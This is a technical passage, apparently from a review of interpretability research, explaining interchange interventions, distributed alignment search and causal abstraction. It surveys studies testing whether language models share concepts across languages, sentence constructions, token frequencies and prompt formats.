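| Deletion | Zero, an average or noise | The network relies on the feature |
| Steering | The base's own value plus a fixed vector | Pushing in this direction changes the output |
| Swap | The value from a source input | The feature carries a particular value, which later layers use as predicted |

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that interchange interventions set a part of the model only to values that occur in the model. But the combination of the inserted value with the rest of the base run may never occur in a normal run, which is one source of misleading results.

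Some experiments fall between swapping and steering. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) studied prompts that refer to a concept only indirectly. For example, a model must complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated concept is "black hole". To obtain a concept's vector, they asked the model to remember the concept while reading an unrelated sentence about Paris, then averaged its activations over that sentence after subtracting the usual background. In five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, replacing one concept's vector with another's shifted the answers towards those that fit the replacement concept.

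This experiment resembles steering in that the inserted vector doesn't come from a run on a source question. But the intervention also removes the old concept. To attribute the effect to the exchange itself, one would have to compare it with versions that only add the new concept or only delete the old one.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

So far, L has been a known part of the network. In practice, concepts are usually spread over many neurons, and training doesn't force them to line up with individual neurons if the next layer can use any direction equally well. Swapping individual neurons can therefore fail even when the network represents the concept perfectly.

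Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two neurons. The network receives x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has to output "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. These neurons are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and suppose we think that h₁ holds x₁. Swapping it should make both inputs 1 and change the output to "true". But the swap replaces the base's activations (−0.34, 0.94) with (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is only 1.54, so the output stays "false".

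Rotating the layer back fixes this. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equals x₂. If we swap only the first combination and convert the result back to the original neurons, the activations become (0.60, 1.28). Their sum is 1.88, and the output is "true", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from data. Let h_base and h_source be a layer's activations on the two inputs, and let Q be a rotation matrix. DAS inserts

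h_new = Qᵀ[ M Q h_source + (I − M) Q h_base ]

where I is the identity matrix and M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each rotated coordinate to be swapped and a 0 for each one to be kept. Q expresses both activations in rotated coordinates, M takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and Qᵀ rotates the result back. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, write the same operation as

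h_new = h_base + W Wᵀ(h_source − h_base)

where the columns of W are the directions of the chosen coordinates, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. This version makes it easier to see that the activation changes only within the chosen subspace.

To find Q, DAS does the swap for many pairs of inputs, measures how far the network's output is from the predicted one, and adjusts Q by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher has to choose the layer, the number of coordinates to swap and the hypothesis used to predict the output.

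Geiger and colleagues used DAS to test whether a network doing the same-or-different task with two pairs of objects first computes the relation within each pair. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces with an IIA of up to 1.00, while the best groups of individual neurons from a brute-force search reached only 0.60. The rival hypothesis, that the layer just stores the identity of the first object, scored about 0.5, chance level. These are the best of three attempts, scored on the same data that DAS used to learn the rotation, so the perfect score may be somewhat too high. The gap between the hypotheses is better evidence, because DAS had the same advantages with both. But DAS can also raise IIA in a large untrained network, which is a reason to be careful with any score from a flexible search.

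A successful swap can leave open which concept a feature stands for. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and looked for a feature that records whether one word entails the other. DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00. They then searched inside this subspace for a smaller part that holds only the identity of one of the words, and found one with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. So BERT seems to have stored the identities of the two words there, rather than the relation between them. Replacing both words has the same effect as replacing the relation, so the original swaps would have succeeded in either case. The same search in the network that compares pairs of objects gave an IIA of about 0.5, so that network apparently stored the relation itself.

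Running DAS at every layer and token of a language model is slow. Chang and colleagues' method first looks for parts of the network where swaps have effects similar to swaps in the algorithm, then runs DAS only on those parts. On multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-2B, this made the search about 20 times faster, with accuracy close to that of the full search on held-out pairs.

### Causal abstraction

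The theory behind these experiments is about whole algorithms. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if it is a correct simplified account of what causes what inside the network. This means that changing something in the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as translating the change first and making it in the algorithm. In the adder, one can insert L's activation from (4, 5, 6) and let the network finish, or set the algorithm's variable S to 9 and add 3, and both give 12.

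In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues state the condition as

τ(Solve(N_i)) = Solve(A_ω(i))  for every intervention i under consideration

N_i is the network under intervention i, and Solve gives the values of all its variables. The function τ translates those values into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Interpretability researchers use a stricter form, called constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own separate part of the network, after a rotation if necessary. Any remaining parts of the network correspond to no variable in the algorithm.

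We translate an activation of L by running the algorithm on the input that produced it and looking up the value of S, the sum of the input's first two numbers. If two inputs give L the same activation but have different values of S, no consistent translation exists, so L cannot be where the network holds that sum.

Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it compares pairs of shapes, then checked the condition in every case. Three shapes and four positions give 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations with two sources. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them. A language model has far too many inputs to check them all, so researchers test a sample and treat IIA as a measure of how nearly the condition holds. Chang and colleagues stress that a high IIA supports the hypothesis for the pairs tested but does not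 by itself establish an exact abstraction.

### Swap graphs

Interchange interventions normally start from a hypothesis, but swaps can also help find one. In a swap graph, each point is an input, and an arrow from input s to input b means that the output on b stays the same when one part of the network is given the value it had on s. Inputs that give the part the same value form a cluster, with arrows in both directions between all its members. What the members of a cluster have in common is a candidate for what the part represents.

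In the adder, for example, swapping the values of L among (1, 2, 3), (3, 0, 8) and (0, 3, 5) doesn't change the output. The same is true of swapping them between (4, 5, 6) and (9, 0, 2). Swapping values between the two groups always changes the output. The first two numbers add up to 3 in every input in the first group and to 9 in every input in the second, while the third number varies within each group.

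A cluster can also be misleading. If the network reported only whether the total is odd or even, inserting a 9 in place of a 3 would not change the output, so the two clusters would merge even though L still held different numbers. Arrows can also run in only one direction. Suppose a network multiplies two numbers, and one part of it holds the second number. Inserting a 3 into the run on (0, 7) leaves the output at 0, but inserting a 7 into the run on (2, 3) changes the output from 6 to 14. It helps to compare detailed outputs, such as the full set of next-token probabilities, and to choose inputs on which the output depends on the part.

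Geiger and colleagues (2021) used a related graph to find the inputs for which a hypothesis holds. They took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network had judged correctly, ran all million ordered swaps between them, and connected two examples only if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted output. The hypothesis holds throughout any set of examples that are all connected to each other. For almost every concept they tested, the largest such set was a significant share of the examples in BERT, which was 88.5% accurate on new sentence pairs. The sets were much smaller in an LSTM, an older type of network that was 46.3% accurate. An average IIA could not have identified these inputs, because a hypothesis that works perfectly for some inputs can have the same average as one that fails occasionally for all of them.

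### When are two features interchangeable?

These pieces give a criterion for when two features are the same concept. Let F and G be the features, and let c(x) be the concept's value for an input x, such as the number of objects in a picture. Let T(b, v) be the output we would expect on base b if the concept had the value v. F and G are interchangeable, relative to a stated set of inputs and these predictions, if

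N(b; F ← G(s)) = T(b, c(s))  and  N(b; G ← F(s)) = T(b, c(s))

for every base b and source s in the set. In practice one reports an IIA for each direction and compares it with the IIA for swapping each feature with itself, F ← F(s) and G ← G(s). If swapping F with itself works only 70% of the time, we can't expect much more from G.

Testing whether two features are the same concept requires swaps in both directions. Suppose feature F is 1 if a picture contains any objects and 0 otherwise, and later layers check only whether F is above zero. Feature G is the number of objects, and later layers use the exact number. For a picture with five objects, replacing F's value with G's doesn't change the output, because 5 is also above zero. Replacing G's value with F's makes the network answer "one" instead of "five". Only this second swap shows that F lacks information that G has.

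The criterion depends on the inputs because two features may agree on everything in the test set and differ elsewhere. If no test picture contains more than one object, F and G pass in both directions. The criterion also depends on the predictions because a test can only detect differences that affect the chosen output. For example, if an adder outputs only whether the total is odd or even, the test cannot show whether two features hold the same sum. So the claim that two features are "the same concept" is incomplete unless the inputs and predictions are specified.

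Two features may also play the same role in different formats. For example, an adder might store the sum of the first two numbers with a minus sign and then subtract it from the third. Inserting a plain 9 when the base input is (1, 2, 3) would give 3 − 9 = −6 instead of 12. Multiplying the inserted value by −1 fixes this, but that multiplication is already a simple alignment map. Swaps between two inputs at the same layer of one model don't need such a map.

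Makou and colleagues swapped activations within single models to compare how the models copy common and rare tokens. After a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, the model had to produce D. Activations from different token-frequency bands were interchangeable, which is evidence against a separate mechanism for rare tokens. An automated search for the connections behind the copying did select different ones depending on how common the tokens were, but the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest of the five models. The study did not test individual features inside a component, so some of those may still be specific to rare tokens.

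## Do different languages, sentence types and inputs use the same concept inside one model?

Swaps within one model don't need an alignment map. Several groups have used them to test whether a model has one concept of "book" for every language, one way of representing a missing object for every type of sentence, or one mechanism for common and rare words. Most found sharing, though it was often only partial.

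### One word in several languages

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer language model, translates single words. Each prompt contains five example translations and then a word to translate. For example, the base prompt might ask for "lemon" to be translated from French to Chinese, and the source prompt for "book" to be translated from German to Italian. The researchers copied the whole activation at the last token of the source prompt into the same layer of the base run and let the model finish. They tried each layer in turn, on 200 pairs of prompts.

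| Layer of the swap | Most likely output | What the swap changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian | The output language |
| Later layers | "book" in Italian | The output language and the concept |

In the early layers, the last token holds nothing specific to the translation. It holds the output language from layer 12, but gets the concept from the earlier token for the French word only at about layer 16. A swap between those layers therefore changes the output language from Chinese to Italian, but the model still translates "lemon". This middle stage was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests those models compute the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

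Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations. The model might represent the concept independently of the language, with one "book" for all languages and a separate record of which language to use. Or it might have only language-specific concepts, such as "German book" and "French book", and a separate translation step for each pair of languages. The results in the table fit both explanations.

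They then moved the swap from the end of the prompt to the word being translated, replacing its activation at a chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model output "book" in Chinese. We would expect this if the German and French words shared a concept, but it could also happen with language-specific concepts if the model translated the inserted "German book" using its German-to-Chinese step.

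Averaging over languages can separate the two explanations. If concept and language are independent, we can write the activation for concept C in language ℓ as z_C + z_ℓ, and the average over k languages is

(1/k) Σᵢ (z_C + z_ℓᵢ) = z_C + (1/k) Σᵢ z_ℓᵢ

If languages share a concept, averaging its representations across languages preserves the concept and blurs only the language. Language-specific concepts need not have a common part to preserve. For example, if "German book" were (4, 0) and "Spanish book" were (0, 4), their average would be (2, 2), which is neither, and the model would have no translation step suited to it.

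The researchers averaged the activations for "book" over five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as their input languages, and inserted the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of "book" in Chinese was higher than with a single source prompt. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such increase, so the gain came from mixing languages and not just from averaging out noise. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B, showed the same improvement. Llama 2 7B could also define the concept from an averaged activation, and its definitions were at least as close to the reference definitions as those it wrote when prompted directly.

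This is good evidence that the activations for "book" in different languages share a large part that later layers use. But the swap replaced the word's whole activation, so it didn't isolate a feature for the concept. One of the five source prompts also translated from Chinese, so it contained the word that the model was supposed to output, and the averaged activation may have carried some information about that word. Dumas and colleagues tested only everyday things that one can draw, not concepts that only one language has a word for, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

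### When shared concepts appear in training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) closed this gap by leaving English and both languages of the base prompt out of the average. For example, for a French-to-English prompt, they averaged over 42 language pairs that included neither French nor English. They used 398 nouns with human translations and counted a swap as successful only if the model produced the whole expected word. Earlier work had checked only the first token, which can't distinguish "organ" from "organizer" if both start with the same token.

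They ran this test on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, which are copies of the model saved during training. Across the checkpoints, for most pairs of languages, the swaps produced the inserted concept at least about as often as the model translated it correctly without a swap. When the output was English, activations from a task in which the model just copied English words were the best source early in training, but the multilingual average worked nearly as well. So the model doesn't seem to learn language-specific concepts much before shared ones.

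The sharing was uneven, though. Swaps improved on ordinary translation most when the output language was English, less for Chinese and least for Russian, which is roughly the order of their shares in the training data. The input language mattered much less. Körner and colleagues suggest that output languages differ in how well they are aligned with the shared concepts. If so, a model could have a good concept of "skirt" and still have trouble producing the Russian word. Swaps also worked less well for rare concepts. With French or Spanish input and English output, they produced more errors than ordinary translation for the least frequent words.

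Native speakers labelled the outputs, and their labels complicate the finding that averaging improves translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a swap, the model translated it as "avocado", which counted as wrong, and with the averaged activation it answered "attorney". Most other languages have different words for the two, so the average contains only the intended meaning. The model also copied the French "tour" into English unchanged, but translated it as "tower" after the swap. In these cases the swap changed which meaning the model chose or stopped it from copying the word, so the higher score doesn't show that the averaged concept is better.

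The labels also show that when a swap failed, the model more often gave a related word, such as "dress" for "skirt", or the right word in the wrong grammatical form, than something completely wrong. An all-or-nothing score doesn't capture this partial sharing.

It is also hard to know the highest score to expect from such tests. When the source and base prompts had the same pair of languages and differed only in the concept, the swap did no better than ordinary translation, and sometimes worse. Körner and colleagues take this to mean that the rest of the base run still contains some of the old concept. A swap between languages can therefore score below 100% even if the languages share the concept completely.

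The main results come from one small model translating single nouns. Further tests on Apertus 8B and OLMo-2 7B, with English as the output language, were consistent with them.

### One dependency in seven types of sentence

In "What did she buy?", the word "what" comes first but is the object of "buy". Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "buy" the gap. Anyone predicting the next word has to keep track of whether there is a filler, because the sentence can end after "What did she buy", but after "Did she buy" we expect an object such as "it".

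Many kinds of sentence contain such a dependency, and many linguistic theories treat them as variants of one structure. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models do too. They used seven constructions and paired each sentence with a similar one that has no gap:

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
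|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy |
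| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy |

For each construction, they used DAS to find a single direction in the activations of Pythia 1.4B that encodes the difference between the two columns. Swapping the value along this direction should make the model predict a full stop after "I know that the man liked", as if the sentence had begun with "I know who". They then used the same direction, without further training, on the other constructions. If the model represented a filler differently in clefts and in questions, a direction learned on questions would have little effect on clefts.

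These studies don't report IIA. They measure how far the swap shifts the odds between two next words. Call the word that fits the base sentence w_b and the one that fits the source w_s. The score is

log [P(w_b) / P(w_s)] before the swap + log [P(w_s) / P(w_b)] after the swap

If "him" is nine times as likely as the full stop before the swap, and the full stop is nine times as likely as "him" afterwards, the score is log 9 + log 9 ≈ 4.4. But if "him" goes from nine times as likely as the full stop to three times as likely, the score is log 9 − log 3 ≈ 1.1. A positive score can therefore mean that the swap pushed the model in the right direction without changing its answer.

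In single-clause sentences, directions learned on some constructions worked significantly better on other constructions than on two control tasks, at every position in the sentence. One control was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. In the other, the verb determined whether a full stop or "him" should come next, as in "the man ran" and "the man liked". The directions had only a weak effect on this second control, so it is unlikely that they simply make a full stop more probable. Results for Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B were similar.

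How well the directions transferred depended on several details of the sentences. Directions learned on sentences about people ("who") worked less well on sentences about things ("what"), even within the same construction, although linguists don't think this difference changes the structure. Transfer was also better between constructions that were grammatically similar. Directions learned on sentences with one clause worked only partly on sentences with two. Their effect was strong up to the first subject, where the two kinds of sentence are still identical, dropped at the first verb and recovered by the second. A single abstract "there is a filler" feature should not depend so much on these details, so it seems more likely that the model has a common component with variations around it. The researchers point out that human grammar may be just as fuzzy.

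### Does sharing run from common to rare?

Boguraev and colleagues also found that transfer from one construction to another could be stronger than transfer the other way. Directions learned on other constructions tended to work well on rare constructions and less well on common ones. Directions learned on common constructions transferred slightly better than those learned on rare ones. Their explanation is that the model sees common constructions often enough to develop a robust mechanism for each, and relies on those mechanisms for rare constructions that resemble them.

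If this is right, one construction can depend on another without the reverse being true. But the trend rests on only seven constructions, and two of them are exceptions. Directions learned on relative clauses transferred poorly even though these are the most common construction, and directions learned on other constructions worked poorly on topicalization even though it is rare. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions resemble the others, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

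Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the test with direct questions and topicalization on a much smaller model. They used checkpoints covering its first 100 million tokens of training, on text meant to resemble what a child hears and reads. They expected better transfer from the common construction to the rare one, but found the opposite:

| Direction learned on | Score on questions | Score on topicalization |
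|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The direction for topicalization keeps 80% of its effect when applied to questions, while the direction for questions keeps only 59% when applied to topicalization. Desai and Nair suggest that the model learns something specific to questions because it sees so many of them. Topicalization also responded poorly to other constructions' directions in the earlier study, so the two results don't directly conflict. But the difference disappeared with further training, so the asymmetry may reflect the stage of training more than the two constructions. Both constructions also scored higher on their own sentences than on each other's, which again suggests partial sharing.

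In the multilingual follow-up, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) found little sign that frequency determines the direction of transfer. They studied 15 languages in four models of about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, testing subject-verb number agreement, name-pronoun gender agreement and filler-gap dependencies. For instance, they learned a direction that makes a model switch from "is" to "are" after "The man near the cabinet", then tried it on the Italian equivalent, where the verb should change from "è" to "sono". Not every language could be used in every test, since Chinese, for example, doesn't mark number in this way.

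For all three dependencies and in all four models, directions transferred to other languages better than to the controls. The directions still mostly worked when the researchers replaced the words that the model had to choose between, which suggests that they don't only encode translations of particular words, such as "are" and "sono". The researchers could not run this check for gender.

Sharing was again a matter of degree. Transfer was weaker between languages whose grammars had less in common, at every position in the sentence and for all three dependencies. Language family predicted transfer less reliably. However, languages with similar grammars also tend to share vocabulary and word pieces, and the study could not separate these effects. Some transfer occurred even between languages with different scripts, so shared word pieces can't explain all of it.

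For the one model whose training data are public, Boguraev and colleagues compared each language's transfer with how much text the model had seen in it. Languages whose directions worked well in other languages also tended to respond well to directions from other languages, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.89. These "hubs" tended to be grammatically close to many of the other languages. For all three dependencies, the amount of training text was a weaker predictor than grammatical closeness. Even for gender agreement, where the amount of text correlated with being a hub at 0.72, grammatical closeness correlated at 0.85. Each correlation covers only 7 to 13 languages, so these figures are suggestive at best, but they are consistent with similarity determining how much two languages share, without either language depending on the other.

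A direction can also transfer between two languages that don't have exactly the same concept. English distinguishes only singular and plural, but Arabic also has a dual, a form for exactly two. Boguraev and colleagues note that the dual might disrupt transfer from English to Arabic, but that their method would not reveal it as part of the mechanism. Swaps between singular and plural could therefore work well in both languages even though only the English plural is used for two objects.

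### Common and rare words

Makou and colleagues ran copying experiments on five Pythia models, using an automated search to find circuits, which are sets of connections that are enough to perform a task. They divided tokens into four bands by how common they are, added a mixed control condition, and ran three searches per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were usually larger. The search also picked different connections for common and rare tokens, which might suggest that models process the two separately.

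The differences between bands look less impressive because the search also finds different circuits for the same band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for the same band had an overlap of 0.385 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit), compared with 0.366 for circuits for different bands.

The researchers then took runs on tokens from different bands and swapped their residual streams at the token where the model makes its prediction. The four models with at least 160 million parameters each gave the source run's answer in at least 94% of swaps for each of the 20 pairs of bands. IIA for swaps between bands differed from IIA within a band by at most 0.004. Unlike languages and sentence types, the bands showed no sign of partial transfer.

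But this swap test is easy to pass. These figures come from the layer where swaps worked best, which in three of the five models was the last layer or the one before it. After the last layer, the residual stream at this token determines the prediction, so replacing all of it there would give the source's answer even if the model had used unrelated mechanisms for the two inputs. The swaps therefore show that the model holds the answer in a common form near the end, but they reveal less about how it computed that answer.

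Moving connections between circuits gives better evidence. Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all conditions and added those the search had selected for only one word-frequency band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and 0.733 on the others. If the added connections performed a computation specific to rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones.

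To check that this test can detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six of these models, deleting components confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network. In these six models, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits for the same rule.

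The copying circuits also seemed to show one-way sharing. In the largest model, circuits for rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on common ones, while circuits for common tokens were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The simplest explanation is that the circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common tokens. In a second search, on the task of choosing between "is" and "are", the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. An asymmetry in transfer can therefore come from the search method, which is another reason to be cautious about the asymmetry between common and rare constructions.

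Predictions for rare tokens settled later, at 78% to 90% of the way through the network, compared with 61% to 72% for common tokens. A swap between a rare and a common token at a middle layer could therefore fail only because one computation is further along than the other, even if both use the same mechanism.

### Swapping a country in a picture

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can also be used to test whether a model uses one concept of a country for every question about its flag. A model that sees a Canadian flag and has to name the country's capital should answer "Ottawa". *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes how to replace "Canada" with "Australia" inside such a model. The method runs the model on an Australian flag with the same question, takes the part of the activation that lies along a chosen set of directions for the two countries, and substitutes it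 for the same part in the run with the Canadian flag. If later layers use this part of the activation to look up the capital, the answer should change to "Canberra".

This is the same operation as in DAS, but DAS searches for directions that make the swap succeed. Here, each direction belongs to a word in the model's vocabulary and is the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases that word's output score, averaged over many examples. Since nobody adjusted the directions for individual words to make the swaps work, a successful swap is less likely to be a product of the search.

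The study reports that such swaps could redirect answers to questions that need several reasoning steps. It also reports that interventions had effects across tasks in models of several families and sizes, which fits the idea that a model uses the same concept to answer different questions.

The effects generally became stronger with more directions per concept. A simpler version of the swap uses only the directions for the two names and exchanges their values within the base run. Larger sets also include other words for the country and words associated with it, such as "maple" in a set of 25 directions for Canada. The stronger effects may mean that the concept is spread over many directions. But a larger set also moves more of the second image's activation into the base run. In the extreme case it would replace everything, which would change the answer without showing anything about countries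 in particular. We would have to decide whether maple leaves are part of the concept of Canada before we could say which set is right.

Pictures and words may share concepts too, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers read the concepts in an activation by ranking all the words in the vocabulary. In one question about a skateboarding trick, "grind" ranked ninth when the model had neither a picture nor a description, and first when it had either. For the Canadian flag, "Canada" ranked first and the Chinese word for Canada third. These rankings show that the concept is readable in the same form from both sources, but not that later layers would process the two values the same way, because the swaps moved values only between runs that both contained an image. A direct test would be to insert the value from a run with the written word "Australia" into a run with the Canadian flag, and the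 reverse.

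## Can directions that point different ways stand for one concept?

If two candidate features are directions in the same layer of one model, the quickest way to compare them is to measure the angle between them. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random vectors with 8,192 entries, for example, is typically about 0.01 in size. It is therefore tempting to conclude from a cosine near 0 that two features have nothing to do with each other, but interventions sometimes show otherwise.

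### Function vectors and concept vectors

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually answer "dirty". Inferring the task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. In 2024, Todd and colleagues traced much of this ability to a small number of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. The sum of these heads' outputs is called a function vector. Adding the function vector for "antonym" to the activations on a prompt without examples, such as "fast:", can make the model answer "slow".

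Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether such a vector stands for "antonym" in general or only for antonyms in one format. They tested seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French prompts and English multiple-choice questions.

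To find the heads for the function vectors, the researchers disrupted the pattern in a prompt ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean →"), replaced one head's output with its average output on intact antonym prompts, and measured

P("dirty") with the replacement − P("dirty") without it

The heads with the largest average effect across relations and formats made up the function vector.

They also selected heads by RSA, without intervening. They compared each head's similarity table for the 1,050 prompts with an ideal table that has a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a relation and a 0 for every other pair, regardless of format. They call the sum of the best-matching heads' outputs a concept vector.

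The two methods selected mostly different heads. In all four models, their top five heads had none in common. The longer lists overlapped somewhat. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two lists of 100 heads shared 28, about three times as many as expected by chance.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different relations had an average cosine of 0.90 when the question type was the same. Concept vectors had an average cosine of 0.55 in the same comparison, and they grouped mainly by relation. Part of that grouping results from the method, because the researchers chose the heads for it. Changing the language mattered less than changing the question type. In an earlier version of the study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch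 and Stevenson, 2025), function vectors from open-ended prompts still grouped by relation across languages.

### Steering within and outside a format

To compare what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix two tasks. Some of the examples are English antonyms, others are French translations of English words, and the last line asks about a new word, such as "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of "salé", the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an "antonym" vector to the residual stream at the last token. These tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

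| Source of the "antonym" vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English prompts | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French prompts | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), which begin French words for "sweet" | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice prompts | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Answers in the multiple-choice prompts begin with an opening bracket. The function vector therefore transferred the format of its source prompts as well as the relation, or even instead of it.

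This example is favourable because the researchers tuned the steering strength on antonyms. Across the other relations and models, function vectors generally had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. Function vectors from Spanish prompts also raised the probability of French translations almost as much as those from French prompts did. These vectors seem to carry something like "answer in a foreign language" rather than a particular language.

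The prompt, rather than the concept vector, determined the language of the answer. In a Spanish version of the test, the prompt mixed Spanish antonyms with English translations and ended with "vivo" ("alive"). A concept vector from English antonym prompts made the model more likely to answer "muerto", the Spanish antonym, rather than "dead".

However, concept vectors, which had the more stable geometry, were much worse than function vectors at starting a task and could do little more than strengthen one already in the prompt. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues reported success rates on prompts without examples of about 58% for function vectors and 2% for concept vectors in Llama 3.1 70B, and 50% and 14% in the 8B model.

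### Several concepts or several carriers?

These results could mean that the model has several concepts, each tied to a format, such as "antonym in a multiple-choice question" and "antonym in an open-ended question". Opiełka and colleagues favour a version of this reading for function vectors, but think that concept vectors represent "antonym" more abstractly. Alternatively, the model could have one concept represented by several directions, which differ because each also carries information about the format.

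The near-orthogonality of the function vectors is compatible with both. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part and a relation part, and all distinct parts are orthogonal. If the format part accounts for 90% of the squared length, two vectors with the same format and different relations have a cosine of 0.9, which is the average the study found. Two vectors with the same relation and different formats have a cosine of only 0.1. So function vectors from different formats could be nearly orthogonal and still contain the same relation part, which is the whole concept.

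Opiełka and colleagues argue that if models represent concepts as directions (the linear representation hypothesis), a shared concept would show up in the cosine. They looked at three heads that ranked among the ten most effective in every format. These heads' outputs on multiple-choice prompts grouped by relation, but they too were nearly orthogonal to the same heads' outputs on open-ended prompts. Here too, a common relation part can be too small to affect the cosine much. Subtracting each format's average vector before computing the cosines would be a better test, because it would remove the format part and leave the relation part.

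The researchers also inserted heads' average outputs from one format into disrupted prompts in another. The table gives the effect of the most effective head in Llama 3.1 70B:

| Source format | Format of the disrupted prompt | Increase in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| French, open-ended | English, open-ended | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | English, open-ended | 0.23 |
| English, open-ended | French, open-ended | 0.22 |
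| Multiple choice | French, open-ended | 0.12 |
| English, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| French, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

The model can clearly use some of what these heads carry on multiple-choice prompts when it answers open-ended ones, despite the angle between the function vectors. Transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts hardly worked. Perhaps the open-ended activations lack something that a multiple-choice answer requires, but to judge that we would need to know how well insertion works from one multiple-choice prompt to another. If that also raises the probability by only 0.02, we can't conclude anything about the concept from the low figures.

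This experiment restores a missing task, whereas an interchange intervention would replace one relation with another. For example, the base could be an English synonym prompt and the source a French antonym prompt. If the feature stands for "antonym", the model should answer with an English antonym, because the base still determines the language, and a French antonym would count as a failure. But if the feature is supposed to stand for "antonym in French", the French antonym is the correct prediction. The interchange criterion can therefore be used to test either concept, but it doesn't settle which one to look for. One could also use DAS to search for a part of the function vector that changes the relation but not the format. Finding one would favour the interpretation that a single concept has several carriers.

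The role of concept vectors in an ordinary run is unclear. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that they might detect the task while function vectors carry it out, or might belong to a separate backup mechanism. Some concepts may not have a format-independent vector. In the 2025 version, no head represented "next" and "previous" consistently across lists and abstract puzzles (the best RSA score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations between words). Yet the 70B model was right 98% of the time on familiar lists such as the days of the week.

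### General and specific directions for truth

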